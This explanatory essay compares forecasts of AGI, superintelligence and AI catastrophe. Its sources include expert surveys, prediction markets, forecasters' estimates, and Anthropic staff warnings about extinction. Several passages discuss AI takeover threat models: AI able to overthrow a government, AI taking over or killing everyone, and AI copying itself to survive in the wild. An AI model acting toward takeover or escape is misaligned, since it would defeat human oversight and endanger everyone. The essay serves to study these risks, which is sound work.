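Surveying many experts may be no more reliable than using a few people's model, because the answers can depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Those asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median answer of 2047, while those asked the same about every occupation gave a median of 2116.

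Asking when machines could do every task is almost the same as asking when they could do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the researchers' answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. Their answers also changed considerably depending on whether they had to give the probability of reaching a milestone by a certain year or the year in which it would reach a certain probability. AI Futures Project concludes that most experts hadn't thought deeply about the subject.

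A large sample reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it can't produce a reliable date from people who have no settled opinion. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because AI has since overtaken mathematicians at proving theorems. It is still a useful warning that a headline from a later survey, such as "experts expect AGI by 2040", means little without the exact question.

People on prediction markets and forecasting sites gain or lose money or points depending on what happens, which gives them a reason to think harder. In December 2025, combining questions from two such sites, Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. That was before the 27-hour time horizon and METR's report on Anthropic, so it doesn't reflect the evidence behind the latest forecasts.

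The date also depends on how a question defines the threshold. One long-running Metaculus question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car. AI could take over all AI research while the question stayed open because robots still couldn't assemble the car. The question would then be a poor guide to the date of an intelligence explosion, though perhaps a better one to when AI could do without people.

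Markets can't price human extinction sensibly, because a bet on it could never pay out. Someone who cares only about the payout should always bet against extinction, however likely it is. Markets can help with earlier milestones, such as a time horizon of 2,000 hours, provided that people will still be alive to settle the bet.

### Individual judgement

In Patel's November debate, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20 percent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. They disagree much more about the most likely timing. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

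Nikola Jurkovic, who works on METR's measurements, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) relies partly on a comparison by Greenblatt, who notes that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic doesn't appear in the *AI 2027* scenario until about March 2027. By that measure, AI progress is ahead of a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. The comparison depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate of how much AI contributed, which Tadepalli disputes.

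Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI all day at work objects that the technology looks nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and thinks it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. An office worker's experience is good evidence about the systems on sale today, but weaker evidence about whether AI can speed up research inside the company that builds it, which has the most capable models and the people best at using them.

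Judgement can account for things that no model includes, but it is often less firm than a precise date suggests. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's spring forecasts, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one commenter claimed to hold views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, the commenter found that their own views were close to Lifland's on both milestones, and admitted that those views weren't very stable.

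Christiano's forecasts are unusual because they cover both the ability to take over and a takeover itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the one-year figure. For three years, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a chance of almost 50 percent if AI companies don't take proactive steps. If the risk stayed at 10 percent a year, the three-year total would be:

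1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

To reach 50 percent, the risk in the second and third years would have to average about 25 percent a year. Christiano therefore appears to think the danger will grow quickly, though part of the difference may come from the condition about AI companies.

Christiano's one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government is also more than three times the 10 percent chance of a takeover in the same year. The two can differ because an AI that could take over might not want to, might fail in the attempt, or might arrive so late in the year that it has little time to try. Headlines often leave out this distinction between what AI could do and what it will do.

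### The September warnings

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, two senior colleagues publicly supported this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads its research on overseeing highly capable AI, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

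Coxon's post had more than 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the reaction. Many people had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, although similar numbers had been public for years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had given a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction, and Amodei a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction.

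The three statements are different predictions. Coxon said "could" and gave a deadline, the end of the decade, about four years away, but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability of 10 percent, but for a period that ends in 2036. Combining the two would give a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030, which neither of them claimed.

Nor did Hubinger date the danger threshold, because a forecast of extinction combines two probabilities:

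P(extinction) = P(AI becomes able to cause it) × P(it causes it, if able)

If the total chance of AI killing everyone within the decade is 10 percent, and an AI able to do this would do it half the time, the chance of AI gaining the ability in that period is 20 percent. If it would do it only one time in ten, AI must be certain to gain the ability. We can therefore infer from Hubinger's estimate only that Hubinger puts the chance of AI becoming able to kill everyone by 2036 at over 10 percent, and perhaps far higher.

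Insurers can calculate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but forecasters have no such records for the chance of human extinction, because it has never happened. Axios explains that people inside an AI company may use "10 percent" to express enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while most people hear a safety warning that they would never accept for an aeroplane. Both interpretations are reasonable, since a person who is very unsure whether a plane will crash shouldn't board it, and the manufacturer isn't excused by being unsure too.

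Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and both it and OpenAI might benefit from regulation that kept out competitors. That could explain some statements by executives, but it doesn't explain Coxon's resignation well. A more likely source of bias is that people who go to work on AI safety were probably already more worried than average. They have also seen models that the public hasn't, so their concern deserves some weight. But outsiders can't tell how much of that concern comes from those models and how much from beliefs they already held.

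### From a milestone to the threshold

The forecasts look less contradictory when each is listed with the milestone it predicts. Most forecasts made in 2026 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Who | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | By November 2027 | About 33% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | By November 2027 | About 10% |
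| Christiano | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | By November 2029 | Nearly 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | More likely than not |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Early 2028 | 50% |
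| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Expected |
| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI | By 2030 | 50% |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | By early 2036 | More likely than not |
| Hubinger | Human extinction caused by AI | By September 2036 | Over 10% |
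| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Within 20 years | Under 10% |
| 2023 survey | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 50% |
| 2023 survey | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 | 50% |

To turn a milestone into a date for the danger threshold, we can add the missing steps:

T = milestone date + time to superintelligence + time to gain physical means

Here the milestone is the automated coder, and "physical means" refers to enough robots and factories for AI to manage without people. The fast case starts in mid-2027, which fits the November update. The middle case uses Halstead's August median. The slow case uses mid-2030, when the time horizon would reach a work-year if it doubled every seven months.

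In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60 percent chance within three. Interpolating between those figures gives a 50 percent chance within roughly two years and four months, which is the middle case. The fast case uses one year and the slow case five.

The fast case allows about two years for physical means, as in *AI 2027*. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a working robot to a vast number of affordable ones, so the slow case uses 15. The middle case assumes five years, which would require superintelligence to build robots considerably faster than human managers could.

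| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Mid-2027 | January 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Time to superintelligence | 1 year | 2 years 4 months | 5 years |
| Superintelligence | Mid-2028 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2035 |
| Time to gain physical means | 2 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| Superintelligence that can survive without people | Mid-2030 | Mid-2036 | Mid-2050 |

Where to stop in the chain depends on the kind of catastrophe. An AI that planned to kill everyone and outlive them would need the whole chain, which takes until mid-2036 in the middle case. If a superintelligence could take over while people still did the physical work, the date would be mid-2031. If a small group could seize lasting power with AI that was merely excellent at programming, hacking and research, the danger might begin close to 2029. Even with the same forecast for the technology, the choice of threshold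 moves the date by more than seven years in the middle case and by 20 years in the slow case.

The chain probably makes the later dates look too early. Each step could take a little less time than expected or a great deal more, as Lifland's 90 percent date of 2070 shows. Adding up the middle estimates of several such steps tends to give too low a total. Some steps might also never happen. But the steps could overlap, which would shorten the total. Companies are already building robots, for example, and won't wait for superintelligence before building more.

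Forecasters have measurements of how well AI writes software, but they disagree about how to extrapolate from them. They have no measurements of how long it would take to get from superintelligence to a self-sufficient robot industry, and the estimates in the table range from two to 15 years. Better data on time horizons would make the first date in the chain more precise but would do very little to narrow the range for the last one.

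## Have earlier forecasts been too late or too early?

AI has mostly succeeded sooner than expected on recent tests that run entirely on a computer. People who expect AI to become dangerous soon often describe this as a general pattern, but driverless cars have taken longer than forecast, and most 20th-century predictions of human-level AI were too early.

### Tests that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a tournament that the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on threats to humanity or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what AI actually achieved by mid-2025:

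| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500.

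Biosecurity experts also predicted slower progress than occurred. Most of those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute did not expect AI to match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting before 2030. In July 2025 the institute reported that AI had done so early that year.

The institute now surveys a standing panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April. At the time, the best model could do software tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months:

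8.4 months / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7.1 months

That is almost exactly METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in January, so the panel was slow to account for the change.

METR's seven-month doubling trend was too slow as a forecast. It started from a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and would have reached 27 hours around December 2027. Kinniment and colleagues reported that figure in November 2026, 13 months earlier. But METR's original paper had also suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A four-month doubling time would have given 32 hours by November 2026, close to the reported 27.

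Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes in the tests. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were mostly the same. The November results use another set of tasks, so the comparison with March 2025 is only approximate.

### Tests that AI passed late

Broad panels have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests, but people who follow AI closely and expect it to move fast have often overestimated it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, which came out that month, was 2 hours 18 minutes.

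The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best score by then was 74.5 percent. Participants in a separate forecasting survey expected 88 percent by the end of that year, but the actual score was 81 percent.

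In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess, but the November tasks were harder than those she was forecasting, so nobody can say which guess was better.

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Skill at chess is easy for computers to measure, so even easily measured abilities can arrive later than predicted. Most of the abilities that arrived earlier than predicted did so after companies began spending billions of dollars on AI and training it directly on problems with checkable answers.

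The choice of tests may also exaggerate how often AI reaches milestones earlier than forecast. METR points out that researchers may tend to build tests in areas where they expect progress soon. A skill that AI is nowhere near acquiring may have no benchmark, so slow progress on it wouldn't appear in the record.

### Cars, drones and carbon capture

The forecasters who underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in new physical technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the actual figure as 10,000. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram respectively, but it cost $7.50.

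Companies promoting self-driving vehicles and delivery drones were too optimistic as well:

| Forecast | Made in | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos: Amazon could deliver parcels by drone | 2013 | 2017 or 2018 | US deliveries began in two towns in late 2022 |
| Ford: a self-driving taxi in large-scale production | 2016 | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
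| Elon Musk: a Tesla drives itself across the United States | 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025 |

These forecasters had products to sell, so their errors are weaker evidence than the errors in the tournament. They were also more wrong about how widely the technology would be used than about whether it would work. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, but Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips every day. Pavement delivery robots, Lee's example, have also worked for years without becoming common.

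One reason for the delay is that a car has to be far more reliable than a model taking a test. Succeeding half the time would be useless on a motorway. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 100 miles and has to improve to one every 100,000. That takes ten doublings. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving software was managing about 0.6 doublings a year, while time horizons in software, mathematics and science were doubling every two to six months:

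- at 0.6 doublings a year, ten doublings take about 17 years
- at one doubling every four months, they take 3 years and 4 months

Self-driving software was still improving exponentially, but at a much slower rate.

Mistakes on the road are also more dangerous than mistakes in programming, and slower to learn from. A model can fail at a million programming problems overnight, whereas a car may drive for months before it meets a rare and dangerous situation. Simulators help only with situations that somebody has thought to simulate. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Each additional taxi, unlike a copy of a program, also has to be built in a factory and needs somewhere to charge and someone to clean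 it.

Some physical technology has spread faster than forecast. The International Energy Agency, for example, underestimated the growth of solar power for many years. Solar panels are identical and mass-produced, and they do little harm when they fail. The lag behind forecasts is therefore worst for machines that have to work safely in varied surroundings, and robots in purpose-built factories might spread more like solar panels than like driverless taxis.

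### Human-level AI, always twenty years away

In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion that same year, thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the century. Both forecasts were too early, and neither man had a way to measure how far machines were from these abilities.

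Later forecasters estimated how much computing the brain does and when computers would match it. The AI Futures Project lists several of these forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. A later model by Davidson gave 2040, but with up-to-date figures for computing and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

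The AI Futures Project seems generous in considering this a surprisingly good record, since Moravec's first date passed without human-level AI and nobody can score the others yet. Kurzweil and Legg look prescient mainly because many people now expect the same dates, and those people could be wrong too. Forecasts of human-level AI have erred in both directions. Those of the 1960s were far too early, while Davidson's model gave a date that was too late by its own logic, because its inputs grew faster than he had assumed.

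### Forecasters who moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025 it released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. It attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project said coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, and in November Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

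A good forecaster may revise a forecast, but the direction of the revision shouldn't be predictable. If Kokotajlo knew that his next revision would move the date earlier, he should move it earlier today. So "it always comes sooner than expected" can remain true only of people who don't pay attention to their own errors.

*AI 2027* is hard to score because different measures give different results. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was going at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in August the AI Futures Project raised this to between 70 and 90 percent. It estimated that AI's speedup of research lagged well behind the other measures, but three months later METR's findings at Anthropic put that speedup ahead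 of the scenario. Evidence from real work instead suggests that AI is behind the scenario. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, the tasks AI could do in the scenario were more than 110 times as long as those it could actually do for staff at OpenAI and Google.

METR's findings also surprised Davidson. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but has only moderately changed the estimated chance that an intelligence explosion will follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

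Amodei's best-known forecast about dangerous abilities is still open, with two years left. In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI could reach the fourth of Anthropic's safety levels at any time from 2025 to 2028. He described this level as AI that could greatly strengthen a hostile state's military power, or that came close to being able to copy itself and survive in the wild. Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy, and the February 2026 version defines its higher danger level for weapons differently. When a company writes the definition, tests the model and announces the result, it can change when a level appears to be reached without any change in the AI. A fair assessment of Amodei's forecast would use his 2024 description and outside judges.

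### Which errors to expect for each threshold

Carlsmith's threshold depends mainly on skills that AI can exercise through a computer, such as hacking and research, so AI could well reach it earlier than broad panels of experts expect. This argument is weaker for political strategy and long-term planning, where success is hard to check and recent fast progress is a much poorer guide to future progress.

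Superintelligence also consists of intellectual abilities, but when it arrives depends on the last skills that AI masters. AI could repeatedly reach milestones in mathematics and programming sooner than forecasters expected, and superintelligence could still arrive later than they expect.

Self-sufficient AI looks most like the driverless car, so forecasts of it are more likely to be too early than too late. The exception would be if a superintelligence could work much faster than the human engineers who worked on the slow projects in the record.

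A forecast of takeover-capable AI involves both kinds of quantity. The attacker's skills might improve as quickly as test scores, while the defences depend on hospitals installing software fixes, governments agreeing on emergency powers and companies replacing old equipment. Those changes, like others in the physical world, tend to happen later than forecast. A forecaster who expected AI to improve too slowly and defences to improve too quickly would put the threshold too late for both reasons.

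### What the record can't settle

The best forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Predicting a test score requires knowledge of recent trends, but extinction forecasts depend on judgements about weapons, institutions and human resilience, and the tournament has provided hardly any feedback on those judgements.

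The passing of time provides little feedback either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 10 percent, and we trust them equally at first. If ten years pass safely, our confidence that the second was right should fall from 50 percent to:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48 percent

If the disaster did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The tournament's next batch of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. The result will be a useful test of views about AI's abilities, but it won't show who is right about catastrophe.

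So a mixed record is mainly a reason for wide uncertainty, not for assuming that the danger is far away. Two people might share a central estimate of twenty years for reaching some threshold, but one is 80 percent sure that it will take between 13 and 30 years, and the other is 80 percent sure that it will take between 4 and 100. If each person's probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first gives practically no chance of reaching the threshold within five years, while the second gives about 13 percent.

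The institute's panel provides a real example. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it by 2039. Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039. Most AI companies would consider this group very conservative.

However, a wide range of dates implies a real chance of an early one only if there is already good reason to think the threshold is reachable. Physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, for example, so uncertainty about its date is no reason to give it a 13 percent chance in the next five years.
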